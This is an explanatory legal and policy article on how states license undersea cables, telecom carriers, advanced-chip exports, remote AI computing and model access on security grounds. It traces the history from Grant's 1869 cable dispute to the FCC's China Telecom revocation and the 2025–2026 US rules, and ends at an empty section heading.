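# Licensing cross-border AI computing and model access on security grounds

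## What would a licence for cross-border computing or model access cover?

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Governments have long required licences for landing undersea cables, carrying international telecom traffic and exporting sensitive goods. When they see a threat to national security, they attach conditions to a licence, refuse it or revoke it. In 2026 the United States extended licensing to the computing power that foreign data centres rent out over a network and, for 18 days, to the use of two particular AI models. No state has a single licence that covers all of these activities. Separate agencies issue separate permissions, and an activity can be covered by none of them.

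### One transaction, four countries

For example, a company headquartered in country A might need compute, the processing power of AI chips, but be unable to buy the chips. It rents time on several hundred of them in a data centre in country B. Its data travels through an undersea cable that comes ashore in country C, then overland to B. The company uses the rented chips to run, or further train, a model made by a developer in country D.

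Something close to this became ordinary business in the mid-2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies in China, unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully, appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of chip importers. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department body that issues export licences.)

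A state could require a licence at several points along the chain. Country C can require one from the owner of any cable that lands on its shore. It could also license the owner of the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which connects the undersea cable to networks on land. The carrier that sells transmission over the cable may need separate permission. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses both cable landings and international carriers. Team Telecom, a committee of security and law-enforcement agencies, reviews foreign participation in those licences for the FCC.

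An exporter had to ship the chips to country B before anyone could rent them, and may have needed an export licence to do so. Once the chips are running, a state can require the data-centre operator to have a licence to serve certain customers. If the company in country A wants its own copy of the model, the provider in country D must send it the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. If the company only sends inputs to the provider's servers and receives outputs, it has model access but never holds the weights. Country D could require the provider to apply for a licence for either activity.

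US export rules can apply outside the United States. Under BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), an item of US origin stays subject to these rules however many times it is resold. The rules also cover some foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or are made directly from American technology. The United States can therefore require a Malaysian operator to get a licence for a service that runs between Malaysia and China. Malaysia also has its own powers. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This requirement obliges operators to report, but not to get permission to continue.

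The company in A holds none of these licences, although it may be the only reason a government wants them. The supplier applies for them, so the government knows roughly as much about the company as the supplier has found out. This is why American rules now emphasise know-your-customer checks, in which a provider finds out who its customers are, who owns them and what they use the service for.

### Licence, condition, refusal, revocation

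The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission" from an agency. "Licensing" includes refusing, limiting and revoking a licence as well as granting one. An "authorization" to operate as a carrier is therefore a licence under the Act, even though it is not called one.

A licence condition is something the holder must do or must not do. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, January 2026) gives examples for certain chips going to China. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties do not gain remote access. Compliance with the screening condition is much harder to observe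 from Washington than compliance with the shipment limit, because it depends on what people do with the chips after delivery.

An agency can withhold a licence before the activity begins or revoke it later, when the holder may have built a business on it. Holders have very different protection against revocation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can generally revoke a licence only after giving written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A cable licensee is entitled to notice and a hearing. A chip exporter has no such assurance, because BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* makes every export licence open to revision, suspension or revocation "without notice".

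### What a licence is not

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until the agency approves it, whereas a ban offers no way to apply. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes this point to data-centre owners about the November 2026 remote-access rule, which does not ban American chips and leaves a route to approval. The difference depends on how the agency handles applications, since refusing every one would have the same effect as a ban.

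"Sanction" has two easily confused meanings. In the Administrative Procedure Act it covers almost any compulsory step an agency takes against someone, including revoking a licence. In foreign policy it usually means an economic sanction, in which a government freezes the property of a named person or country, or forbids dealings with them, because of who they are or what they have done. A licence requirement normally applies to an activity, whoever performs it. The Entity List, which BIS maintains, has features of both. It names particular foreign parties, as a sanction does, but requires anyone who wants to supply them to get a licence.

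In an investment review, a government examines the purchase of a company or a stake in one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does this for American businesses. It looks at who will own the business, so it has nothing to review when a foreign customer rents chips without buying shares. Team Telecom asks similar questions about foreign owners, but its findings inform a decision on a telecom licence.

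A cloud company may voluntarily promise a government that it will screen its customers, and may even sign a document saying so, but it could lawfully have operated without signing. If a licence includes the same promise, the company must keep it as a condition of its permission to operate.

### Export, and the acts that count as export

Most of the American controls on AI hang on one word. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". The section belongs to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Three related terms carry the controls further:

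- A **reexport** is the shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Singapore sends American chips on to Thailand.
- An **in-country transfer**, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The item need not move.
- A **deemed export** happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats it as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

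Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology counts as released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or hears about it in conversation. An engineer in California who walks a visiting Chinese colleague through controlled source code has, for legal purposes, exported it to China.

Renting a chip did not fit comfortably into any of these definitions. Remote access means using chips or software in another place over a network without receiving them. For years, BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a similar BIS opinion from 2014, under which customers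 who use a program in the cloud without downloading it receive no export. Model access looks much like this, since the user gets answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines. However, BIS gave these opinions on particular facts and never offered them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

The November 2026 rule gets around the difficulty by treating a change in the chips' end use as an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian data centre installs American chips to serve local banks and two years later begins renting them in bulk to a Chinese developer, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule, partly because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant the power expressly. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but it had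 not become law when the rule appeared.

### Security and foreign rights

These regimes share two grounds for refusing or revoking a licence. The first is security. BIS argues in the preamble to its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that large amounts of rented computing power can train models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts, because BIS does not see the same threat in them.

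The second ground is older and less familiar. Under the U.S. Code's *Submarine Cables* chapter, which dates from 1921, the government may withhold or revoke a cable licence when doing so will help secure landing rights abroad or maintain the rights and interests of the United States or its citizens in foreign countries. For example, if a foreign government let only its own national company land cables and turned an American firm away, the United States could refuse that company a landing in Florida until the foreign government let American firms in. It could do this as a bargaining move even if the cable posed no danger to anyone. "Foreign rights" in this sense are rights that the licensing state and its citizens hold or seek abroad. They do not include the rights of foreigners whom a refusal harms, such as a data-centre operator in Malaysia that loses its largest customer.

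A measure can put pressure on other governments without falling under the second ground. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also face possible consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. But the purpose is still security, because BIS wants those governments to help stop diversion, the rerouting of chips to prohibited users. Winning market access for American firms would be a different purpose, and it is not one stated in the remote-access rule.

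### What needs a licence in the United States in December 2026

A D:5 company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China, Russia and Iran). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance from May that the chip controls apply to such companies' subsidiaries wherever they are located.

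Total processing performance (TPP) is the BIS measure of a chip's computing power. It equals twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them just exceed the 12 million threshold for the remote-access rule.

| Activity | Is a licence needed? | Who holds it | Who issues it |
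|---|---|---|---|
| Landing or operating an undersea cable | Yes, unless the whole cable lies within the continental United States | Cable owner or operator | FCC, with the Secretary of State's approval |
| International carrier service | Yes, under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 | Carrier | FCC |
| Export of advanced chips | Yes for D:5 companies anywhere and for many destinations; since November also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports monthly | Exporter or reexporter | BIS |
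| Large-scale remote computing for D:5 companies | Yes, above 12 million aggregate TPP at foreign data centres | Chip supplier at the time of sale; data-centre owner or operator if the use changes later | BIS |
| Model access | No general requirement | Nobody | Nobody |

The rule in the fourth row took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving D:5 companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule as written also leaves a large gap, because it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre if those chips have never left the United States.

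The "no" in the last row needs qualifying. In June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is-informed letters, which tell a named company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. These letters imposed the 18-day requirement, which has lapsed. The November rule removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 (National Law Review, 2026). But a model provider can still need a licence because of its hardware. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer uses remote computing to train or supply models for D:5 entities. A provider that serves Chinese companies from a large data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence for the chips, though not for the model.

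Permission under one row does not count as permission under another. An FCC licence to land a cable does not authorise anyone to ship chips to the data centre it serves. Exemptions within the BIS rules can also be narrow. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a data centre that qualifies for the recommender-system exclusion may still need a licence under other parts of the EAR. If country C in the chain were the United States, and the chips and model were also American, the cable owner, the carrier, the chip exporter and the data-centre operator could each need a separate licence, and no agency would have approved the transaction as a whole.

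## Why can a cable licence be refused to win rights abroad?

The power to refuse a cable licence as a bargaining move comes from a single sentence in a 1921 U.S. statute, *An Act Relating to the landing and operation of submarine cables*, which lawyers now call the Cable Landing License Act. The Act made it unlawful to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written licence from the President. Congress passed it while the Navy was keeping an American company's cable off a Florida beach, largely for commercial reasons, and that dispute explains much of the wording.

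### The text of section 2

Under section 2, the President may withhold or revoke a licence if he is "satisfied after due notice and hearing" that doing so will have any one of three effects:

- help to secure rights to land or operate cables in foreign countries;
- help to maintain the "rights or interests" of the United States or its citizens in foreign countries;
- promote the security of the United States.

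The word "or" joins these grounds, so neither of the first two depends on a security threat. The President also does not have to show that a refusal will produce landing rights. He only has to be satisfied that it will "assist" in securing them. The ground about rights or interests is in one way broader than the one about landing rights, because it is not confined to cables. Read literally, it would let a President withhold a cable licence because a foreign government was mistreating an American oil company. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept that reading.

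Section 2 also lets the President grant a licence on terms that assure just and reasonable rates and service. Congress mentioned no other purpose for terms, although the FCC now routinely attaches security conditions. No licence may give its holder exclusive rights to land or operate cables in the United States. That ban helps the government bargain for rights abroad, because it would be hard to object to foreign monopolies while granting them at home.

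The Act also applied to existing cables. Unlicensed ones could keep running for only 90 days, so foreign companies already in business had to apply for a licence. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Withholding or revoking of licenses by President; terms and conditions of licenses* (2023), Congress has amended the wording of section 2 only once, in 1934, when it replaced a reference to the Interstate Commerce Commission with one to the FCC.

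A later executive order passed the President's powers to the FCC. The FCC needs the Secretary of State's approval to grant or revoke a licence, but the order does not mention approval for a refusal. Giving the State Department a say makes sense because the law has diplomatic aims and a telecom regulator is poorly placed to judge what a foreign government might concede.

### Grant and the French cable

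Presidents demanded reciprocity long before they had a statute to rely on. *The Reconstruction of Federalism* (Swett, 2022) traces the practice to a cable that the French Atlantic Cable Company, a largely British business based in London, planned to land in the summer of 1869. The French government had given the company a 20-year monopoly on telegraphy between France and the United States. Massachusetts had given the company permission to land the cable, but Congress had not. President Ulysses S. Grant's administration objected that France was presuming to control American waters and that the monopoly shut out American firms.

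Congress was in recess and had passed no general law on cable landings. Grant let the cable land at Duxbury, Massachusetts, that July, on condition that the company give up its monopoly and obey any rules Congress later made. The company still had its monopoly in December, but France cancelled it in March 1870, and the company received formal American approval in June.

This is about as clean a success as reciprocity has had, because the only obstacle was a single concession that the government that made it could cancel. The success did less for competition than Grant might have hoped. By 1871 the French company had joined a cartel of cable companies that set prices and shared profits, and in 1873 the cartel's leading member bought the company.

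In 1875 President Grant told Congress the conditions he would set for new cables until it passed a law. He would oppose any cable whose concession came from a country that did not let American cables land and connect to its land lines. The cable company also could not merge with another cable line, and it had to give priority to government messages and accept limits on its charges. Swett finds that most later administrations applied these conditions, but Congress never put them into a general law. Grant had blocked one bill in 1871, partly because it left out reciprocity.

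Presidents therefore spent half a century enforcing a policy whose legal basis was unsettled, and companies knew it. In 1891 and 1892 another French company tried to avoid the State Department's requirements by getting state legislatures' permission for new landings.

### Western Union and the Miami cable

The legal basis came under serious challenge in 1920. Western Union, an American company, had agreed to lay a cable from Miami Beach to Barbados, where it would meet a cable from Brazil laid by the British-owned Western Telegraph Company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921) that Brazil had given the British firm a monopoly, which prevented American companies from running their own cables directly to the United States.

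President Woodrow Wilson's administration refused permission to land the cable. His Secretary of State, Bainbridge Colby, had written to him that American businesses in the British company's territory complained that it delayed their private messages and revealed the contents to help British competitors. The letter appears in *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the British telegraph museum PK Porthcurno. A foreign company that reads American messages is arguably a security problem as well as a commercial one, so this case already mixed the grounds that Congress later listed separately.

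The Navy sent four destroyers to stop the cable ship, with authority to use force. They could not act outside American waters, so the ship left the end of the cable on a buoy just over three miles from the beach and laid the rest towards Barbados. The Navy also stopped Western Union from laying a short line between Miami and Miami Beach. The company said it needed the line for its Key West traffic whatever happened to the Barbados cable, according to letters printed by the legal scholar George Grafton Wilson in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (1922).

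As a workaround, Western Union then proposed to splice one of its three existing cables between Key West and Cuba into the unfinished line. The President revoked the permit for one of the Cuban cables. Long (1920), the American minister in Havana, reported in *The Minister in Cuba (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State* that Cuba's president would probably suspend Western Union's concession there if Washington asked. Long heard this from the Havana attorney of All America Cables, who was not a neutral witness because the company was a rival of Western Union.

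The government also asked the courts to stop the landing, and lost twice. The Second Circuit judges accepted that Congress could permit or forbid cables, but noted that permission had sometimes come from Congress and sometimes from the President, and that companies had sometimes laid cables without asking anyone. They did not think this history proved that the President could permit or forbid cables on his own, and they leaned towards the view that Western Union could land. Wilson thought the policy had been well established since 1869, with occasional exceptions. Both views can be right, because presidents had followed a fairly steady policy without clear authority for it.

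Meanwhile, Western Union's separate suit to stop the Navy from interfering had reached the Supreme Court. *Foreign Cables* (1921), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion, reports that Charles Evans Hughes, Colby's successor, told a House committee the litigation had created an emergency. The government feared that rich foreign cable companies would stifle American competition. Congress passed the Act while the case was pending. The President now had the power by statute, and a permit from a state legislature could no longer replace a federal licence.

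Hughes used the new law. In a July 1922 telegram, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, he described the refusal at Miami as part of a "long established policy" against cables from countries that denied similar privileges to American companies. The telegram also shows that the bargain had become awkward. The British company had offered to waive its monopolies on the east coast of South America, but All America had monopolies of its own on the west coast. The waiver would take effect only when the governments concerned had accepted waivers from both companies, so Western Union's licence had to wait for Argentina.

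Argentina answered on 11 August, two years after the destroyers had put to sea. The American ambassador, Riddle (1922), reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Riddle) to the Secretary of State* that its foreign minister no longer saw the British company's contract as an obstacle to giving an American company equal privileges. PK Porthcurno dates the end of the dispute to June 1922 and credits the courts, but Hughes's telegram shows that the licence was still outstanding in July. The courts had also ruled before the Act gave the President the power they doubted he had. American pressure probably deserves more of the credit than the courts.

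The refusal at Miami caused trouble for the United States elsewhere, though. That same summer, Britain was opposing American requests to land cables in the Portuguese Azores. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State* reports what a Foreign Office official said when Harvey asked about this. The official said that the British government had taken special note of one company's objections to the Azores cables because the refusal at Miami was hurting that company. He added that a licence for Miami would not guarantee an end to the opposition. Britain was evidently partly retaliating and partly defending a position it would have defended anyway. It was still pressing Portugal in April 1923, according to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *The Italian Embassy to the Department of State* (1923).

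### From reciprocity to a presumption of entry

In 1995 the FCC made reciprocity a formal test for foreign carriers that had market power at home and wanted to provide international service from the United States. Under its order *Market Entry and Regulation of Foreign-Affiliated Entities*, the FCC would ask whether American carriers had "effective competitive opportunities" in the applicant's home market. A legal right to enter that market was not enough; the FCC also looked at the terms on which the established carrier would connect a newcomer's calls, and whether a regulator could enforce them.

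The FCC applied the test in this form only briefly. In February 1997, 69 governments agreed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their basic telecom markets. Later that year, in *Rules and Policies on Foreign Participation in the U.S. Telecommunications Market*, the FCC dropped the test for applicants from WTO members and presumed instead that their entry was in the public interest. The presumption covered cable landing licences as well as carrier authorisations. The FCC could still refuse an applicant that posed a very high risk to competition or raised serious concerns about security, law enforcement, foreign policy or trade. Applicants from outside the WTO faced the old test until the FCC abolished it in 2014.

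The WTO agreement had secured, in dozens of markets at once, much of what the FCC had been seeking one applicant at a time. WTO rules on treating members equally would also have made the old test hard to defend. The FCC's newer presumptions against applicants have a different purpose. Its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) presumptively disqualifies any applicant controlled by a "foreign adversary", however open the applicant's home market is to American carriers. But Congress has never repealed the grounds for refusal based on landing rights and foreign interests, so the FCC could return to them.

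### Could the same bargain work for computing?

The following case is hypothetical, because the 1921 Act covers only cables and the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing is based on security. Suppose state A has many AI data centres, and firms from state B rent time in them. B does not let A's companies build data centres or sell cloud services in B. A therefore requires a licence for rentals to B's firms and refuses to grant any until B opens its market.

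There is a reasonable case for refusing a licence to win rights abroad. A single cloud company has little leverage over a foreign government, but a state has a good deal if it controls computing that B's developers need. Grant's complaint about unequal treatment also applies, because B's firms use A's industry while B keeps A's firms out. If A states its demand clearly, B knows how to end the refusal, which it often doesn't when the refusal is on security grounds.

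The argument depends on four premises:

1. A can actually cut B's firms off from the computing they need.
2. B's government controls the barrier and can remove it.
3. A can tell whether B has removed it.
4. B gives way before the cost to A exceeds the value of the access.

Substitutes are the main threat to the first premise. A cable has to come ashore somewhere, and the United States could send destroyers there. Even so, Western Union soon found a possible route through Cuba. B's firms could rent computing in a third country or go through a reseller, without having to lay a cable. If A has data centres but no control over the chips used elsewhere, its refusal will mostly send customers to its competitors. The United States is better placed because its export rules apply to American chips abroad, but it would have to police third countries as well. A refusal also gives B a reason to build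 its own data centres and chips, which would weaken any later threat.

B's government can remove some barriers but not others. France could cancel the monopoly of 1868 by itself. By 1922 Hughes was dealing with agreements that, he said, only the two parties to each could cancel. A limit on foreign ownership of data centres would resemble the French case, since B's government could repeal it. But if A's companies cannot build in B because there is too little electricity, no concession from B's government will help them soon.

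It may also be hard to tell when B has complied. A landing right is a single permission that an American company either had or did not have. But B could formally allow foreign cloud companies to sell there and then keep them out with data-storage rules or by never buying from them. The FCC faced this problem in 1995, so it examined the practical conditions of entry as well as legal rights. A licensing agency would need to examine B's computing market in a similar way, and keep doing so after granting the licences.

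If A refused licences, its own data-centre operators would lose B's custom immediately, while any gains would come later and perhaps go to other companies. Western Union, itself an American company, waited at least two years to use a cable it had already partly laid. B could also retaliate, as Britain did over the Azores, perhaps outside computing, by restricting minerals or equipment that A's data centres depend on.

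Another objection would apply even if all four premises held. If A can refuse the same licence for security or for market access, foreign governments have to guess the real reason. Suppose A refuses B's firms a licence on security grounds, and B offers to open its market. If A accepts, that suggests the security concern was never serious, and other governments will be slower to believe the next one A raises.

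The November rules already leave room for this suspicion because they exempt American-headquartered companies that receive chips in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. The exemption has a plausible security reason, since American authorities can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A law could reduce the suspicion by requiring the agency to state the ground for each refusal and the conditions for lifting it, though officials could still call a trade dispute a security problem.

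The 1921 Act may already allow an indirect version of the bargain. Its ground about foreign interests is not limited to cables, so the United States could try to refuse a cable licence to a company from B because B shuts out American data-centre firms. That would stretch the word "maintaining", since those firms have no business in B yet to maintain. It would also put pressure only on countries whose companies want to land cables in the United States.

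Most states that refused licences to win rights abroad would probably fail, if only because the other government could turn to substitutes. The United States might succeed against a government that depended on American chips and could meet a specific demand by changing a single law. Even then, it would do better to pursue the demand in trade negotiations, as it did for telecoms in 1997, than through security licensing, because it needs other governments to believe that its security refusals are really about security.

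## How are telecom licences conditioned, refused and revoked on security grounds?

Since 2019 the FCC has refused a licence to one Chinese state-owned carrier and revoked the licences of several others on security grounds, relying heavily on advice from Team Telecom. In 2025 and 2026 it turned much of what it had decided in these individual cases into general rules for undersea cables. It has also proposed restrictions that would extend to Chinese carriers' data centres.

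### One application, from filing to monitoring

Suppose an American company that is 15% owned by a fund in Singapore wants to land an undersea cable in Oregon. The company applies to the FCC, which exercises the President's power over cable landings under Executive Order 10530 of 1954. Under rules that the FCC adopted in August 2025, the company must name every investor with an interest of 10% or more, describe the cable system and explain why a licence would serve the public interest. It must also certify that it has a plan for managing cybersecurity and physical risks, and say whether any service provider linked to a "foreign adversary" will help to operate the cable. The FCC takes its list of foreign adversaries from the Commerce Department: China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime of Venezuela.

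The FCC publishes the application and refers it to Team Telecom. It did this with every cable application until June 2026, according to its announcement of an exemption for some of them (FCC, 2026). President Donald Trump gave Team Telecom a formal structure in April 2020 with Executive Order 13913. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the published draft of its June order, lists the Attorney General as the committee's chair and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security as its other members. Its advisers include the Secretaries of State and Commerce and the US Trade Representative.

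Executive Order 13913 gives the committee 120 days for an initial review, beginning only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions. The Oregon company might have to explain whether the Singaporean fund can appoint directors, or which employees can log in to the cable's control system from abroad. If the committee finds a risk that standard conditions would not deal with, it has another 90 days for a secondary assessment.

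The two periods add up to seven months, but the Telecommunications Industry Association complained in *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight* that the time to license a cable had risen within five years from about nine months to well over three years in some cases. If the committee met its deadlines, the slowest applications spent most of their time outside the two review periods.

At the end of its review, the committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend refusal, or recommend a licence on condition that the company signs a mitigation agreement. In this contract, the company promises the security agencies to run its network in certain ways. The FCC makes its own decision but gives considerable weight to the agencies' views on security. If it grants the licence, it makes compliance with the agreement a licence condition, so a company that breaks the contract can also lose its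 licence.

The agencies keep monitoring the company afterwards. They can demand reports and inspect its facilities, and Executive Order 13913 lets the committee review an existing licence and recommend new conditions or revocation. A company that passed its review in 2021 could therefore face another if its owners changed or the agencies changed their view of the owners' home country.

### What mitigation agreements require

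The terms vary with the applicant, but most agreements deal with the same few subjects:

- The company restricts who can enter the landing station or log in to the network's control systems, and it screens those people.
- It gives the agencies a list of its main equipment and suppliers, and they can object before it installs or replaces anything important.
- It keeps certain customer records in the United States and controls the network from there or from another approved place.
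- It reports security incidents within a fixed time. Under the fast-track procedure of June 2026 the limit is 72 hours, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*.
- It accepts inspections or outside audits, and names a person whom the agencies can hold responsible for security.

Such an agreement works only if the agencies can trust the company to some extent. They can inspect a landing station, but they cannot watch every login, and they usually learn about security failures from the company. This need for trust decided the China Mobile case.

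### Pacific Light and China Mobile USA

Google, Facebook and a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data Communication, planned the Pacific Light Cable Network. The cable would run about 13,000 kilometres from the Los Angeles area to Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. Dr Peng, a Chinese telecom group, controlled the Hong Kong company. In June 2020, when ships had already laid much of the cable, Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the direct connection to Hong Kong.

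The committee's reasons concerned China more than the applicants' conduct. It cited Beijing's efforts to collect Americans' personal data, Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services, and Beijing's tightening control over Hong Kong. It also feared that the cable would help make Hong Kong a regional hub, so that more traffic between the United States and the rest of Asia would pass through Chinese territory.

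Team Telecom would accept the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines if the companies signed mitigation agreements. Google and Facebook withdrew their original application and filed a new one without Hong Kong or their Hong Kong partner. In December 2021 Team Telecom announced agreements under which the two companies would assess the risk to sensitive data every year and be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours. The FCC granted the licence the following month.

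The FCC never ruled on the Hong Kong landing, because the applicants dropped it first. An adverse recommendation was enough to stop the connection, so there was no formal refusal that a court could review. The security agencies blocked only the landing they objected to and let the rest of an expensive cable go into service.

A conditional licence was not an option for China Mobile USA, a subsidiary of the state-owned carrier China Mobile. It applied in 2011 to carry international traffic to and from the United States, and the agencies reviewing the application took almost seven years to respond. In July 2018 they recommended refusal, the first time they had done so for a carrier on security and law-enforcement grounds. The FCC unanimously agreed in May 2019.

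The FCC found that the Chinese government could use its ownership of China Mobile USA to make the company spy on or disrupt American communications. It also concluded that a mitigation agreement would not help, because the agencies would have had to rely on the company to report its own failings and did not believe it would do so if Beijing told it to keep quiet. The company had never held the licence, so the refusal did not cut off anyone already using a licensed service.

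### The revocation of China Telecom (Americas)

China Telecom (Americas), the subsidiary of another state-owned carrier, had been operating lawfully for almost two decades and held section 214 carrier licences. In 2007 it gave the security agencies a letter of assurances, an earlier and shorter kind of mitigation agreement, and the FCC made compliance with the letter a condition of the company's international licences.

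The agencies recommended revocation in April 2020. The FCC then took these steps:

1. Later that month it ordered the company to show cause, meaning to explain in writing why it should keep its licences.
2. In December 2020, after reading the company's answer and the agencies' response, it opened a formal revocation proceeding and invited more written evidence.
3. In October 2021 it revoked the licences and gave the company 60 days to stop the services they covered.

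The FCC gave several grounds. The Chinese government owned and controlled the company's parent and could force the company to cooperate, with no independent court to stop it. The company could use its position in American networks to read, store, disrupt or misroute traffic. The FCC also found that the company had not been fully candid with the government and had wilfully broken two of the five promises in its 2007 letter.

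These grounds gave the FCC two legal routes to end a carrier's authority. In an April 2026 proposal, the FCC said it had revoked some carriers' authority to protect national security, and in certain cases had also terminated it because the carrier failed to satisfy conditions. A carrier can contest a finding that it failed to satisfy conditions by showing that it kept its promises, but it can do much less about a national security finding, because it cannot change Chinese law or who owns its parent company.

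China Telecom had sixty days to close the services that needed a section 214 licence, but it stayed in business in the United States because it also sold services that did not need one. Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the company still connects more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries.

### What evidence the courts required

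China Telecom (Americas) asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to overturn the revocation, and lost in December 2022. In August 2023, the court also upheld the FCC's March 2022 revocation of licences held by Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet. Both companies belonged to the Chinese state-owned group CITIC. They were much smaller than China Telecom (Americas), and their business included prepaid calling cards.

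In both cases the court asked whether "substantial evidence" supported the FCC's findings, meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept them, even if another might not. The FCC could predict a risk from who owned the companies, what Chinese law could make them do, and what they could do with their equipment and customer records. It did not have to prove that Beijing had already used any of them for spying. The judges were reluctant to replace the government's predictions about national security with their own.

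The government had submitted classified material about China Telecom, but the court found the public record sufficient to rule for the FCC. This matters because a company facing revocation can at least read and answer public evidence.

The companies' other main complaint was that they never had a live hearing with witnesses and an independent judge. The court held that written submissions were enough, because the companies had received notice of the allegations and several chances to answer them, and had not shown what live testimony would add.

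These rulings make it considerably easier to revoke a licence on security grounds. In both cases, however, the FCC had found that the Chinese state owned the companies and that they had given the government incomplete or misleading information. The rulings therefore offer less support for revoking the licence of a foreign-owned company that has always told the truth.

### The presumptions of August 2025

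In August 2025 the FCC made general rules for cables out of much of this reasoning. It had previously looked for a security risk in each application. Now it presumes that certain applicants should not have a cable licence, and they have to persuade it otherwise. The presumption covers three groups:

- companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over;
- companies on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk;
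- companies that have lost or failed to obtain any FCC approval on national security and law-enforcement grounds, together with their affiliates and subsidiaries.

China Telecom's loss of its carrier licences now counts against it if it applies to land a cable. The FCC also presumes that it should reject any cable that would land in a foreign-adversary country, whoever owns it. If Google and Facebook proposed the Hong Kong connection today, they would have to overcome that presumption, whereas in 2020 Team Telecom had to make the case against the connection.

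The August rules also cover companies that use a cable without owning it. A cable owner often sells an indefeasible right of use, which is a long-term right to part of the cable's capacity, or leases capacity for a shorter period. The customer may then install its own terminal equipment (SLTE). Cable licensees may no longer make or extend such a deal if it would let a foreign-adversary company install, own or manage this equipment on a cable that lands in the United States.

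For cables already in service, the FCC chose to require disclosure rather than revoke licences. A licensee that falls within the presumptions, or whose cable lands in a foreign-adversary country, can keep operating but must file an annual report on its ownership and operations. This avoids cutting off working cables, but it also lets owners keep licences that the FCC would probably refuse them as new applicants.

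The FCC also adopted a written hearing process for refusing or revoking cable licences, much like the one the D.C. Circuit had accepted for carriers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had reminded the FCC that the 1921 Act requires notice and a hearing, and had warned about uncertainty for companies that invest heavily in cables. A written process addresses the hearing requirement more fully than the uncertainty, since investors still cannot know which country the Commerce Department will add to its list next.

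Cable owners also objected to a separate presumption about an applicant's character, which covers past violations. Communications Daily's *Subsea Cable Industry Lobbies FCC's 10th Floor on Licensing Draft* (2025) reports that the North American Submarine Cable Association pointed out that companies had previously admitted violations, settled with the FCC and kept their licences. The association wanted the presumption to exclude violations already corrected through such a settlement or a compliance plan. The version in force applies to material violations of the 1921 Act and certain security-related offences within the past 20 years.

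### A licence for the equipment at the end of the cable

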